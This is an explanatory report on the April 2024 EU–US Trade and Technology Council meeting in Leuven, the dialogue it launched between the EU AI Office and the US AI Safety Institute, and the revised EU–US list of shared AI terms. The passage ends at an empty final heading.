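# The April 2024 EU–US Trade and Technology Council meeting in Leuven and the dialogue between the EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute

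## What was the Trade and Technology Council, and what did it agree on AI in Leuven?

The EU–US Trade and Technology Council was a forum in which American cabinet members and European commissioners met about twice a year from 2021 to 2024 to coordinate policy on trade and new technologies. Its sixth ministerial meeting, held in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024, was the last under President Biden. The two sides announced there a dialogue between two new public bodies working on AI safety: the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, and the US AI Safety Institute, which then belonged to the American standards agency NIST. They also published a revised list of AI terms with shared definitions.

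### How the Council worked

President Biden and the EU's leaders set up the Council at their Brussels summit on 15 June 2021. The White House's *Joint Statement—U.S.-European Union Summit Statement* (2021) lists its goals as increasing trade and investment, avoiding new technical barriers, and finding common ground on technology, standards and supply chains. The EU had proposed the Council. According to Erik Brattberg's *Adaptation or Atrophy?* (2024), a policy brief for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, laid the groundwork in proposals for the incoming Biden administration. Trade relations had been turbulent during Donald Trump's first term, and neither side had much appetite for full free-trade talks. The Europeans still hoped for better access to the American market, while Biden's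 officials mainly wanted European alignment on China.

The council first met at ministerial level in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. The same five people co-chaired that meeting and the one in Leuven: Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai for the United States, and Commission Executive Vice-Presidents Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis for the EU. Between meetings, officials in ten working groups worked out the details on subjects such as export controls, investment screening, supply chains and online platforms. The group on technology standards was mainly responsible for AI, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021).

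The six meetings, with dates from the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council* and a selection of results from the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council (2021-2024)* (2024), were these:

| Date | Place | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2021 | Pittsburgh | Work programme; joint principles on AI and on export controls |
| 15–16 May 2022 | Paris-Saclay | Export controls against Russia; a mechanism for sharing information on international standards |
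| 5 December 2022 | College Park, Maryland | Joint Roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management; study of AI's effect on the workforce |
| 30–31 May 2023 | Luleå, Sweden | First work on an AI code of conduct; Quantum Task Force |
| 30–31 January 2024 | Washington, D.C. | Endorsement of the G7 code of conduct for AI developers |
| 4–5 April 2024 | Leuven, Belgium | Dialogue between the two AI bodies; common vision for 6G |

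The Leuven meeting came only nine weeks after the one in Washington. According to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council in Leuven*, the first day consisted of side events, a tour of the chip research centre imec and a reception for 250 guests. The formal session lasted one morning, which is enough time for ministers to approve a text their officials have already negotiated, but little more.

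### What kind of text the Leuven statement is

That text was a joint statement, which the White House (2024) and the Commission each published. Governments use joint statements to record what they agree on and what they plan to do. Unlike a treaty, which binds states because they consent to it, the Leuven statement contains no consent to be bound. It also has no procedure for settling disputes and no penalty for inaction. Most of its promises begin with "intend to", "plan to" or "will continue to", the usual wording for governments that want to avoid a legal duty.

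When the leaders set up the Council in 2021, they also agreed that its work would be "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either side, so nothing that ministers settled there could oblige Congress or the EU's legislators to change a law. After the first meeting, in Pittsburgh, each side published its own version of the joint statement, with its own name first. According to a note in the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), both versions are equally valid.

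A joint statement has political force. Officials can cite it when they ask for staff time, and outsiders can publicly hold ministers to it. But that force depends on people in office still wanting the result, and a new government can let the promises lapse without formally withdrawing.

### The commitments on AI

In the AI passage, both sides first "reaffirm" their commitment to a risk-based approach, meaning that safeguards should grow with the harm that a particular use of AI could do. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would face heavier demands than a spam filter. The ministers had already agreed at the Council's first meeting, in Pittsburgh, that rules should be proportionate to the risks of different uses. Both governments could endorse this approach without moving closer to each other's policies, because it can include both binding law and voluntary guidance. In the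 Pittsburgh annex on AI, the Americans took note of the Commission's proposal for a law with requirements for high-risk uses, and the Europeans took note of a risk management framework that the US government was developing for companies to follow voluntarily. By April 2024 the European Parliament had voted for the AI Act, the EU's binding law, and the United States had no comparable statute.

In the Leuven statement, the two sides "encourage" developers of advanced AI in the United States and Europe to further the application of the G7's code of conduct. The G7, a group of large democracies, had issued this voluntary code in October 2023 under its Hiroshima Process. Under the code, developers should test their systems for risks before and after release, report publicly on what the systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. This part of the statement continued earlier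 work, and its wording is weak because it leaves the effort to companies and requires nothing further of the two governments.

The Council was only partly responsible for the origin of the code. The European Commission counts the code as "initiated" at the Luleå meeting, and Brattberg credits a voluntary EU–US code with laying the foundation for the Hiroshima Process. But the G7's leaders had already called for that process at their summit earlier in May 2023, before ministers met in Luleå. The EU and the US were able to begin work on a code through the Council, and the G7 then brought in more countries.

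The dialogue between the EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute was the only new undertaking on AI, and its wording was the firmest of any AI item. The heads of the two bodies had already briefed each other on their mandates. Now the bodies "committed to establishing a Dialogue", particularly to foster an exchange of scientific information on topics such as benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models), potential risks and future technological trends. The ministers set no start date or budget and did not specify what the exchange should produce.

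Accounts published at the time described a more ambitious dialogue than the joint statement did. According to the European Commission's press release, *EU and US continue strong trade and technology cooperation*, the dialogue is about "developing tools, methodologies and benchmarks" for evaluating AI models, which is joint technical work and goes well beyond exchanging information. Romane Armangau (2024) wrote in *China's shadow loomed over sixth EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, a report for Euronews, that the two bodies would set benchmarks and draw red lines, but the joint statement doesn't mention red lines. Anyone who later assesses whether the dialogue did what was promised will reach different answers depending on which description they use.

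In the same passage, the ministers linked the dialogue to the Joint Roadmap, the December 2022 plan for shared terms, standards and evaluation tools. The revised list of terms, which came out of that plan and continued work from 2023, is the only AI item that the two sides reported as finished. They said they had "further developed" the list after consulting stakeholders and published an updated version, which required no further action from anyone.

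The EU and US had also agreed on joint AI research before Leuven. On 27 January 2023, the US State Department and the Commission's digital directorate signed an arrangement on "AI for the Public Good" at a virtual ceremony linking the White House and Brussels (European Commission, *The European Union and the United States of America strengthen cooperation*, 2023). *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023) lists its five fields as extreme weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health and medicine, electricity grids, and agriculture. The partners also intended to share their findings with countries that lacked the means to do such research.

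Fourteen months later, the ministers in Leuven reported "substantial progress" on extreme weather, energy, emergency response and reconstruction, meaning that the working groups had defined milestones in those areas. They described the work on health and agriculture more vaguely, as having made "constructive progress". No forecasting tool or data set was ready to announce, although some work had begun. American and European officials and scientists had held an online workshop on digital twins, which are computer models of a real place or system that users can experiment on. Digital Watch's *EU-US workshop explores AI and Digital Twins for climate change adaptation* reports that they discussed sharing data, computing power and software. The weather group, which has a working page hosted by the European forecasting centre ECMWF, was exploring better forecasts of tropical cyclones and had picked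 two use cases in early 2024.

The European half of this research was still running two years later. The European Union's *Harnessing AI for a Sustainable Urban Future* (2026), a set of presentation slides, describes an "AI for Public Good" platform that helps emergency services allocate resources during wildfires, with support for floods and landslides to follow. The slides do not mention the United States, but that is only weak evidence that American participation had ended.

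The weakest commitment concerns Africa. The two sides "will continue to explore opportunities" to work with Britain, Canada and Germany in a donor partnership, so that their foreign aid helps African educators, entrepreneurs and ordinary citizens use AI. This work was already under way, and the commitment is hard to break because it only requires the two sides to explore opportunities.

AI took up a small part of a long document. Ministers also adopted a common vision for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and research funders on both sides signed an arrangement to work on it together. Ministers announced three-year extensions of two semiconductor arrangements, one for early warning of shortages and one for openness about subsidies. They released a comparison of their digital identity standards and welcomed a new forum with mineral-producing countries. The two sides were still negotiating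 an agreement on critical minerals, and they reached a partnership on the subject only in April 2026. AmCham EU's *EU-US critical minerals agreement* (2026) welcomed the partnership on behalf of American companies in Europe.

### How the meeting went down

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, called the AI commitment a welcome step. In the same release, its vice president for digital trade, Jonathan McHale, said that the details, particularly on standards, would determine how useful the dialogue would be (CCIA, 2024). His caution was reasonable, since the text gave few details.

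The journalist Armangau saw no major new announcements and noted that the disputes over steel and aluminium tariffs and over the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's package of green subsidies, were still unresolved. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, said at the meeting that the Council existed because Europeans had had "some difficulties communicating" with the Trump administration, and that it had reopened a channel between the two sides.

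Much of the commentary was about the coming elections, for the European Parliament in June and the American presidency in November. In January, Vestager had said she wanted to keep the Council, "maybe as a second generation", according to Agence Europe's *EU hopes to maintain EU-US Trade and Technology Council*. On the eve of the Leuven meeting, a senior EU official said in the South China Morning Post's *EU and US officials seek trade and tech alignments* that the aim was to make cooperation attractive to whoever held power next. The newspaper doubted that anything on the agenda would appeal to Trump. DGA Group's *Eclipsed by Elections?* (2024), a consultancy's analysis from the following week, described the Council's future as "TBD". Brattberg, writing between the two elections, saw a serious risk that Trump's officials would treat it as a relic of the Biden years and abandon it. He thought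 some technical cooperation on digital matters might survive without political direction.

### Was the Council worth having?

Brattberg thinks the Council was more than the "talk shop" its critics called it, but he concedes that it was largely ineffective at resolving serious disagreements or delivering clear policy. When the Inflation Reduction Act angered European governments in 2022, Biden and von der Leyen set up a separate task force to deal with it. Talks on steel helped to hold off a new round of tariffs but ended without the agreement on green steel that both sides had wanted. Companies and civil society groups felt they had little real say. He thinks the twice-yearly meetings made matters worse by putting pressure on working groups to produce something to announce on subjects that needed more time.

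The defenders' best example is how quickly American and European officials used the Council to coordinate sanctions and export controls after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The working group on export controls had existed for five months by then. By the time of the Leuven meeting, the two sides were sharing information on which export licences they had granted or refused, and they kept a common list of high-priority goods to stop Russia from getting round the restrictions. Brattberg adds that settling old trade disputes was never the Council's main purpose, and he mostly blames trade politics in Washington for the lack of progress on trade.

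The Russian case shows that regular contact between officials can help in a crisis, but it is a poor guide to what the Council could do on AI. In 2022 both sides already had export control laws and wanted the same outcome, so they could immediately turn an understanding between officials into binding measures. On AI, the EU was completing a binding law while the United States relied largely on voluntary commitments. Brattberg counts the Joint Roadmap, the code of conduct, the shared definitions and the link between the two AI bodies among the Council's achievements, but all of them depended on continued goodwill.

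The Leuven statement gave no date for a seventh meeting. The ministers wrote that they intended to use the rest of 2024 to ask American and European stakeholders for their views on the Council's future. The European Commission added in its press release that technical work would continue in the meantime.

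## What did the EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute promise, and what did they do?

When ministers announced the dialogue in Leuven, the EU AI Office had formally existed for six weeks and the US AI Safety Institute for five months. The Office was preparing to enforce a binding law, while the US institute relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. Their first session, in Washington on 11 July 2024, dealt mostly with subjects other than testing advanced AI models.

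### Two bodies with different powers

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) is the Office's legal basis and took effect on 21 February. The Commission acted before the AI Act passed because it wanted preparations to begin as soon as possible. It placed the Office inside DG Connect, its digital department, and told it to develop ways to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. The Office would also watch for unforeseen risks, collect complaints and investigate possible breaches of the Act.

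According to the European Commission, the AI Act allows it to evaluate general-purpose AI models, request information and corrective measures from the companies that make them, and apply sanctions. It could do none of this in April 2024, because the Act did not enter into force until 1 August and its rules for general-purpose models applied later.

The US Commerce Department announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST. No statute established it. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were still asking Congress to authorise it, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The institute could not force a company to hand over a model. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests, but those commitments were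 voluntary.

Congress gave the US institute $10 million in initial funding for the 2024 fiscal year. Part of the money was for experts in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The Office's initial budget was €46.5 million, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison from about September 2024 by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The two sums are hard to compare because the Office also had to promote AI in European industry and coordinate national regulators. The Commission took the Office's money from an existing programme that also pays for cybersecurity and supercomputing, and several governments, including those of Denmark, Finland and Sweden, asked how it would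 redistribute the funds, as Kroet reported in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (2024).

At that point the Commission expected to need about 100 people. By 29 May, when it named Lucilla Sioli as head of the Office, the plan had grown to 140, and it still had to recruit some 80 of them, according to *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* (Kroet, 2024). Recruitment was slow. In December the German MEP Axel Voss counted about 85 staff, with only around 30 working specifically on the AI Act, and called the Office "massively understaffed" in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Only a rough figure is available for the US institute. CSIS found that the more established safety institutes each had 20 to 30 staff, most of them technical experts.

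CSIS expected the Office's safety unit to reach about 50 people, which would have made it larger than its American counterpart. But in early September the unit still had no head, and the Office had no chief scientist. The US institute had appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as its head of AI safety within 74 days, by the Centre for Future Generations' count. The European vacancies were a serious handicap for a scientific dialogue, because the Office had not yet filled the posts that would normally have conducted it.

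### What they could share

The two bodies could easily share much of what they knew, because methods for testing a model, software for running the tests and research on how models fail need not contain any company's secrets. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines cooperation between the Office and the British AI institute, which, like the US institute, relied on voluntary access to models. It recommends joint work where the information is not sensitive, and separate work where a test requires proprietary information or special access to a model. The same advice would suit the Office and the US institute.

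Confidential test results were much harder to share. If a developer let the US institute test an unreleased model, and the testers found that it gave useful help with building a biological weapon, the Office would want to know. But the developer may have agreed to the test only on condition that the results stay with the institute, and it could fear that the Office would use them in an investigation. If the institute passed them on anyway, other companies might stop cooperating. The Centre for Future Generations likewise thinks that the Office's double role as a safety institute and a regulator could make it harder to win companies' trust.

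The EU also faced a legal obstacle to sharing confidential information with the US institute. Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may exchange such information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them. The US institute did not regulate anyone, so it probably would not have qualified, and the Leuven statement mentions no such arrangement.

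Both sides still had reasons to talk. The Office had to oversee the drafting of a code of practice for the developers of the most advanced models, and almost all of these developers were American. CSIS argued that working with the EU in the International Network would give the United States a chance to influence the safety practices that the EU might later apply to these companies. A direct dialogue offered the United States the same chance, and the Europeans could learn from an institute that had better access to the developers.

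### The wording of the promise

The Leuven statement, as published by the White House, left the two bodies considerable freedom. The scientific exchange was to take place among their "scientific entities and affiliates", so other public agencies could join. Benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends are listed only as examples, after the words "such as", so the two bodies could discuss other topics instead without breaking the promise.

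Officials had settled this wording before the ministers arrived. A few days earlier, a Commission spokesperson had described the planned cooperation in almost the same words to Science|Business (2024), a news service on research policy.

The dialogue was meant to advance the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), which was far more specific. In it, the two sides said they intended to agree on criteria for metrics and methods for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy, then build a public online collection of those that met the criteria. They also planned to study existing tools from companies, universities and standards bodies to find gaps and common ground.

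The two sides planned a tracker of existing and emerging AI risks, using data on incidents in which AI had caused harm. They also wanted "interoperable" tests, whose results both sides could understand and use. The Roadmap warns that this is difficult because accuracy alone does not show whether a system is fit for use. That also depends on where people use it and what happens when it fails. A program that misreads one medical scan in twenty might be good enough to decide which scans a doctor looks at first, but not to replace the doctor.

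The first steps were to set up three expert groups, write work plans and choose methods. The long-term objectives were to create shared benchmarks and forecast future risks. The two sides set no deadlines, and they stated that the collection of metrics would not constrain either side's regulation. They could therefore develop a common test and still disagree about what a company must do if it fails.

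Several outside accounts of the Leuven meeting matched the Commission's more ambitious description of the dialogue. Science|Business reported that the two bodies would "work together on tools" to evaluate AI models. CSIS and the Atlantic Council (2024), another Washington think tank, wrote that they would develop such tools together. The Commission's phrase, "developing tools, methodologies and benchmarks", also appears in its January decision as one of the Office's tasks under the AI Act. The press office may simply have reused a description of the Office's work within the EU.

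Vestager also made promises that went beyond the text. At the press conference she called the EU–US commitment "broader in scope" than the agreement the United States had just signed with Britain. "It's not just testing, it's everything that comes with it," she said, mentioning benchmarks, methodologies and an understanding of each other's regulation. She expected the dialogue to lead to "something much more tangible" than the Roadmap.

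Science|Business reported that her main worry was harm to individuals, such as a university rejecting a student because of skin colour or an AI system wrongly refusing someone a mortgage. The US institute concentrated on the safety of the most advanced models. These concerns overlap only partly, and a benchmark for unfair lending decisions would reveal little about whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The statement's phrase "potential risks" covered both, so the two sides could sign it without deciding which kind of risk to prioritise.

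### The session of 11 July 2024

The dialogue began three months later at the Commerce Department in Washington. The fullest account is NIST's press release from the following day, *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024). Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, and Roberto Viola, the head of DG Connect, opened the meeting. Kelly led the technical discussion with Sioli, whose appointment had taken effect less than four weeks earlier.

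The American participants included experts from the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the State Department and NOAA, the weather and oceans agency. The European experts came from the AI Office, another part of DG Connect, the Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European weather forecasting centre ECMWF. Academics and civil society representatives joined for one session, on watermarking.

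They discussed watermarking and content authentication, computing infrastructure for governments, and "AI for societal good", which in practice meant weather modelling. A watermark is a hidden signal that software can detect in an AI-generated picture, recording or text. Authentication tools attach a record of where a file came from and how people have edited it.

Benchmarks were the first topic named in Leuven, but none of the three headings on the Washington agenda concerned them, and NIST does not mention any benchmark.

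The dialogue did better on potential risks. People can use synthetic pictures and voices for fraud or political deception, and watermarking is one way to limit the damage. The two bodies expressed a shared interest in exploring good practices and tools for watermarking, promoting them in their own work and continuing to exchange research. Watermarking was a convenient place to start because much of the work does not require access to a company's unreleased models. The US institute was already working on deepfake detection. But watermarking addresses only a small part of the risks from advanced AI, and it does not help anyone find out what a model can do.

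Computing infrastructure was the topic closest to future technological trends. It had some bearing on safety because public bodies need powerful computers to run and test large models. NIST does not describe what the officials said about it, so it is unclear whether they discussed testing, scientific research or buying machines.

Weather modelling appeared in a different part of the Leuven statement, on joint research for the public good. The way the Commission organised the Office helps explain why it was included. According to EUbusiness, one of the Office's units handles international work on AI for good, including weather modelling, cancer diagnosis and digital models for reconstruction. This work had little to do with evaluating the dangers of general-purpose models.

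The officials also repeated their wish to build an international network of AI safety bodies, which governments had announced as an aim in Seoul in May. NIST reports no shared benchmark, joint test of a model or new evaluation tool. This is not a serious failing for a first meeting, especially since one of the two bodies was still hiring most of its staff. The session fulfilled the promise to establish a dialogue, and the exchange on watermarking fits the promise to share scientific information. But the session fell well short of the joint development of tools that the Commission's press release had described.

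### After the first session

On 16 September 2024, senior officials from both sides met online to review the Council's work. The US International Trade Administration's *Readout of U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Deputies Meeting* (2024) records that they "welcomed work on the Joint Roadmap" but lists no results. The European Commission's *EU and US high-level officials meet to take stock of ongoing cooperation* (2024) mentions AI only in a general sentence about the importance of continued collaboration.

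Neither summary mentions a second session of the dialogue, a joint paper or an exchange of staff. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because the summaries cover many subjects, from subsea cables to solar panels, in a few paragraphs, and staff at the two bodies could have held calls or commented on each other's drafts without announcing it. The two bodies had another chance to talk in November, when both attended the International Network's first meeting and synthetic content was again on the agenda, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024).

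The EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute almost certainly did not test a model together in 2024. Thurnherr and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the Office had not carried out any technical evaluations and was still filling the post of lead scientific adviser. The Office later built up its technical staff, with more than 40 people in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe.

### The agreement with Britain

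On 1 April 2024, three days before the Leuven meeting began, the United States signed a memorandum of understanding with Britain on cooperation between their AI safety institutes. Commerce Secretary Raimondo signed for the Americans. The official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), uses the same cautious language of intention as the Leuven statement. Its plans are nevertheless more concrete:

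| Subject | EU–US dialogue | US–UK memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of models | Exchange of scientific information on benchmarks | A shared approach, including methods, infrastructure and processes |
| Joint test | Not mentioned | At least one, on a publicly accessible model |
| Staff exchanges | Not mentioned | The institutes intend to explore them |
| Sharing of information | Scientific information on topics such as risks and trends | Across all their activities, within the limits of laws and contracts |

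Vestager had a point when she called the European commitment broader, at least if it included interpreting each side's regulation. But it is much harder for an outsider to check whether two bodies have deepened their collaboration than whether two institutes have tested a model together.

The British and American institutes did carry out a joint test, evaluating OpenAI's o1 before its release, according to Thurnherr and colleagues. This went further than the memorandum, which provided only for a test on a model that was already public.

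The more precise wording probably explains only part of the difference. Neither institute was a regulator, so developers had less reason to fear that sharing results would lead to a penalty. The British institute also had a head start. According to the Centre for Future Generations, it published its first progress report 81 days after its founding and by then had hired experienced researchers from leading AI companies. Even if the ministers in Leuven had promised a joint test, the Office would have had few people to run it.

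## What did the revised list of shared AI terms change?

The second edition of the shared list, which the two sides published in Leuven, added 13 terms to the original 65 and reworded 24. The most important addition was a definition of "AI system" that closely follows the one in the AI Act. The list still has no definition of "risk", although both governments call their approach to AI risk-based.

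### Why the two sides wanted common definitions

In the Joint Roadmap, the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council called shared terms essential for the two sides to manage risks in compatible ways. If American and European officials mean different things by "bias", a company that sells software for ranking job applicants in both Chicago and Madrid may have to run two sets of tests and write two sets of documents. Engineers who compare American and European test results face the same problem with words such as "accuracy". Csernatoni (2023), in a background paper on the Council's AI work, also wanted the two sides to begin by defining popular words such as "trustworthy", "robust" and "human-centric".

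The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* came out in May 2023. Its common terms were meant to improve legal certainty, reduce the cost of complying with rules and help people identify new risks sooner. The document did not aim for "complete harmonisation" of the two legal systems, and it left out terms that legislators on either side were still defining, so as not to interfere.

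The list is not binding on any legislature, court or standards body. A European judge deciding whether a program is an AI system must apply the AI Act, and an American judge must apply American law. Even the European Commission's guidance on this question, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), is not binding, and it states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A joint glossary has even less weight and matters only if people choose to use it. Drafters of technical standards, for example, could start from wording that experts on both sides have already accepted.

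### The authors and the five clusters

Six experts from the Trade and Technology Council's working group on technology standards wrote the second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. Jesse Dunietz, Reva Schwartz and Elham Tabassi worked at NIST, and Irina Orssich at DG Connect. The other two were Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and Gry Hasselbalch of InTouchAI.EU, a European AI policy project. The six adapted most definitions from laws, standards and research, some of it their own. One source for "human-centric AI", for instance, is a book by Hasselbalch.

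The experts kept the five clusters of the first edition:

| Cluster | Terms in first edition | Amended | Added | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI lifecycle | 21 | 9 | 8 | Machine learning, training data |
| Measurement | 6 | 1 | 0 | Accuracy, validation |
| Technical system attributes | 15 | 7 | 2 | Neural network, large language model |
| Governance | 2 | 1 | 0 | Auditability, standard |
| Trustworthy | 21 | 6 | 3 | Bias, safety |
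| Total | 65 | 24 | 13 | |

The revision added nothing to the measurement cluster, even though benchmarks were the first topic ministers named for the dialogue. The list still doesn't include "benchmark". For five of the six measurement terms, the first edition gave no European definition and used American wording from a national security commission.

The second edition is harder to use than the first. The 2023 edition printed the European, American and joint definitions side by side, so readers could see what each side had started from. The 2024 edition printed only the joint definitions, and only for new and amended terms, so anyone who wants the whole list needs both documents. An annex names "deep learning" among the amended terms, but the text has no entry for it. There are therefore 36 entries instead of 37, and readers can't tell how the experts changed that definition.

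### How the experts revised the list

The Commission and NIST invited comments through an online form between 27 October and 24 November 2023 and received 34 contributions. The European Commission (2023) told contributors that it would publish their contributions. The experts set aside comments that were off-topic or concerned terms still before legislators, and they gave special attention to proposals backed by authoritative sources.

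Of the 65 terms, 41 drew comments. The experts judged that the suggestions for 14 of these did not meet their criteria. They considered changes to the other 27 and made 24.

The experts selected nine of the 13 added terms as new, partly from suggestions they had received: data augmentation, feature engineering, knowledge representation, loss function, prompt, prompt engineering, expert system, confabulation (a chatbot's plausible but false answers) and data leakage. The other four, "AI system", "training data", "deep fake" and "lifecycle of an AI system", have an unexplained asterisk in the annex. It almost certainly marks terms held over from the 2023 first edition, which listed 41 terms as "pending" because legislators or other institutions were still working on them. That list includes three of the four by name and a close equivalent of "AI system", "artificial intelligence (AI)".

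The experts took their entries for "training data" and "deep fake" almost word for word from the AI Act. The European Parliament had already approved the Act, so the list had no chance to influence how the law defined these terms.

Many of the amendments removed comparisons between machines and people. The 2023 list described machine learning as imitating "the way that humans learn" and a neural network as a computer system "inspired by living brains". The revised list defines machine learning as adjusting a model's parameters until it performs a task well, and says most neural networks draw "only loose inspiration from biology". It also defines autonomy by how far a system can operate without human involvement, which is easier to check than the degree of self-government used in the earlier definition.

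The experts drew one doubtful conclusion from the consultation, that the lack of comments on 24 terms (not the same 24 that they amended) was evidence of "an emerging consensus" among people who work on AI in Europe and America. Someone who is happy with the definition of "structured data" has little reason to comment, and neither does someone who has never read it. Thirty-four contributions in four weeks is also a small, self-selected sample. By the experts' reasoning, the comments on the other 41 terms would be evidence of disagreement about 63% of the list. The experts would have had a better case if they had asked people to accept or reject each definition.

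### "AI system"

There is no old wording to compare here, because the first edition left the term pending. The experts took the new definition from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries whose AI principles both sides support. It closely resembles Article 3(1) of the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces it, and differs more from the American definition in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024):

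| Element | Shared list | AI Act | US statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Defined by humans |
| Method | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Perceives environments, builds models of them and uses these to formulate options |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
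| Autonomy | Varies between systems | Required, at varying levels | Not mentioned |
| Adaptiveness after release | Varies between systems | Possible but not required | Not mentioned |

All three definitions have roots in the OECD's work. The January 2021 American statute closely matches an earlier OECD definition, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces. The EU's legislators finished later and could use the OECD's updated version. They wanted their definition to be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*. The similarity between the shared list and European law is therefore due more to the OECD than to the Trade and Technology Council.

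The difference over objectives is the most relevant to AI safety. A model can pick up goals in training that nobody wrote down, and the European Commission notes in its guidelines that implicit objectives may arise from training data. The phrase "explicit or implicit" describes such a model better than "human-defined" does. The missing word "content" in the American statute probably matters less, since a lawyer could argue that a chatbot produces text through a series of predictions.

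Even if the EU and US used identical wording, they could disagree about which programs count as AI. The Commission's guidelines exclude some traditional chess programs, which evaluate positions by fixed rules, and simple forecasts based on averages. The shared list has no such exclusions, so an American agency could accept its definition and still classify these programs differently from the Commission.

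### "Trustworthy AI"

The 2024 edition added only a sentence about respect for human rights and democratic values to the definition of trustworthy AI. The rest came from the first edition, which inserted a list from NIST between two points from the EU's expert group on AI. The expert group had written that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and that the people and processes behind a system must be trustworthy too. NIST's list included reliability, safety, security, accountability, privacy protection, fairness and results that people can understand.

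Neither side had to give anything up, which made agreement easy but left the definition vague. "Lawful" means compliance with all applicable laws, so the same system could count as trustworthy in Texas but not in France. The characteristics can also conflict. Strong privacy protection may prevent a company from collecting the data on ethnicity that it needs to check whether its software is fair. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, notes in its *Glossary of Terms* (2024) that NIST recognises such trade-offs and wants developers to balance the characteristics based on how people use the system. The joint definition does not mention balancing.

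### "Bias" and "harmful bias"

The revision made a clearer difference to the entries on bias. In the first edition, the entry for "AI (or algorithmic) bias" covered only harmful bias, which it described as systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes. A separate entry for "harmful bias" dealt mainly with people's conscious and unconscious prejudices. The two entries overlapped, and both treated bias as bad.

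In the second edition, "bias" means an AI system's "differential treatment of different groups". It becomes "harmful bias" only if it has negative effects, such as unfair or discriminatory outcomes. A medical program that uses different blood-test thresholds for men and women is biased, but the bias is not harmful if the thresholds reflect real biological differences and improve diagnosis. A program that misses more heart attacks in women because its developers trained it mostly on data from men has harmful bias.

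The distinction lets testers report a difference between groups before anyone decides whether it is wrong. This is useful when the testers work for one government and another government makes that decision. But the list does not define "harm", so it offers little help with the decision. It also omits the statistical meaning of bias, a consistent error in one direction, which had appeared in the American column of the first edition. The joint definition therefore does not cover a weather model that always forecasts two degrees too warm.

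### Which safety terms are missing

The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's Joint Roadmap had listed "risk", "harm", "risk threshold" and "interpretability" among the terms to define, but neither edition has an entry for any of them. "Risk" is the hardest omission to explain, because the AI Act's definition (the probability of harm combined with its severity) was available and the experts had borrowed other definitions from the same article. Their bibliography contains a note on where to find a definition of "risk", possibly left over from another glossary.

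The revised list still does not define artificial general intelligence, foundation models, generative AI, misuse or incidents, all of which were on the pending list in 2023. The Commission had said that work on the Roadmap would put special emphasis on generative AI. The experts added entries for prompts and confabulation that use the term "generative AI" without defining it.

The EU and the US already had their own terms for the most powerful models. Under Biden's executive order of October 2023, a "dual-use foundation model" has at least tens of billions of parameters and could perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons. The AI Act's category of "general-purpose AI model" does not depend on how dangerous a model is, and its "systemic risk" is a separate concept that includes threats to fundamental rights. A model could therefore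 belong to the European category without belonging to the American one. The revised list gave the EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute no common term for the most powerful models, which were the ones they most needed to discuss.

Two safety terms have entries, but the experts left them unchanged in 2024. For "safety", the first edition quoted a European definition from Dario Amodei and colleagues about accidents that happen, for example, when developers give a system the wrong objective. The joint version uses broader wording from an international standard, under which AI systems should not endanger life, health, property or the environment. The entry for "red-team" describes people who simulate attacks on an organisation's computer security. Biden's order already had a wider definition that included looking for harmful outputs and unforeseen behaviour in an AI system.

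### Who has used the list

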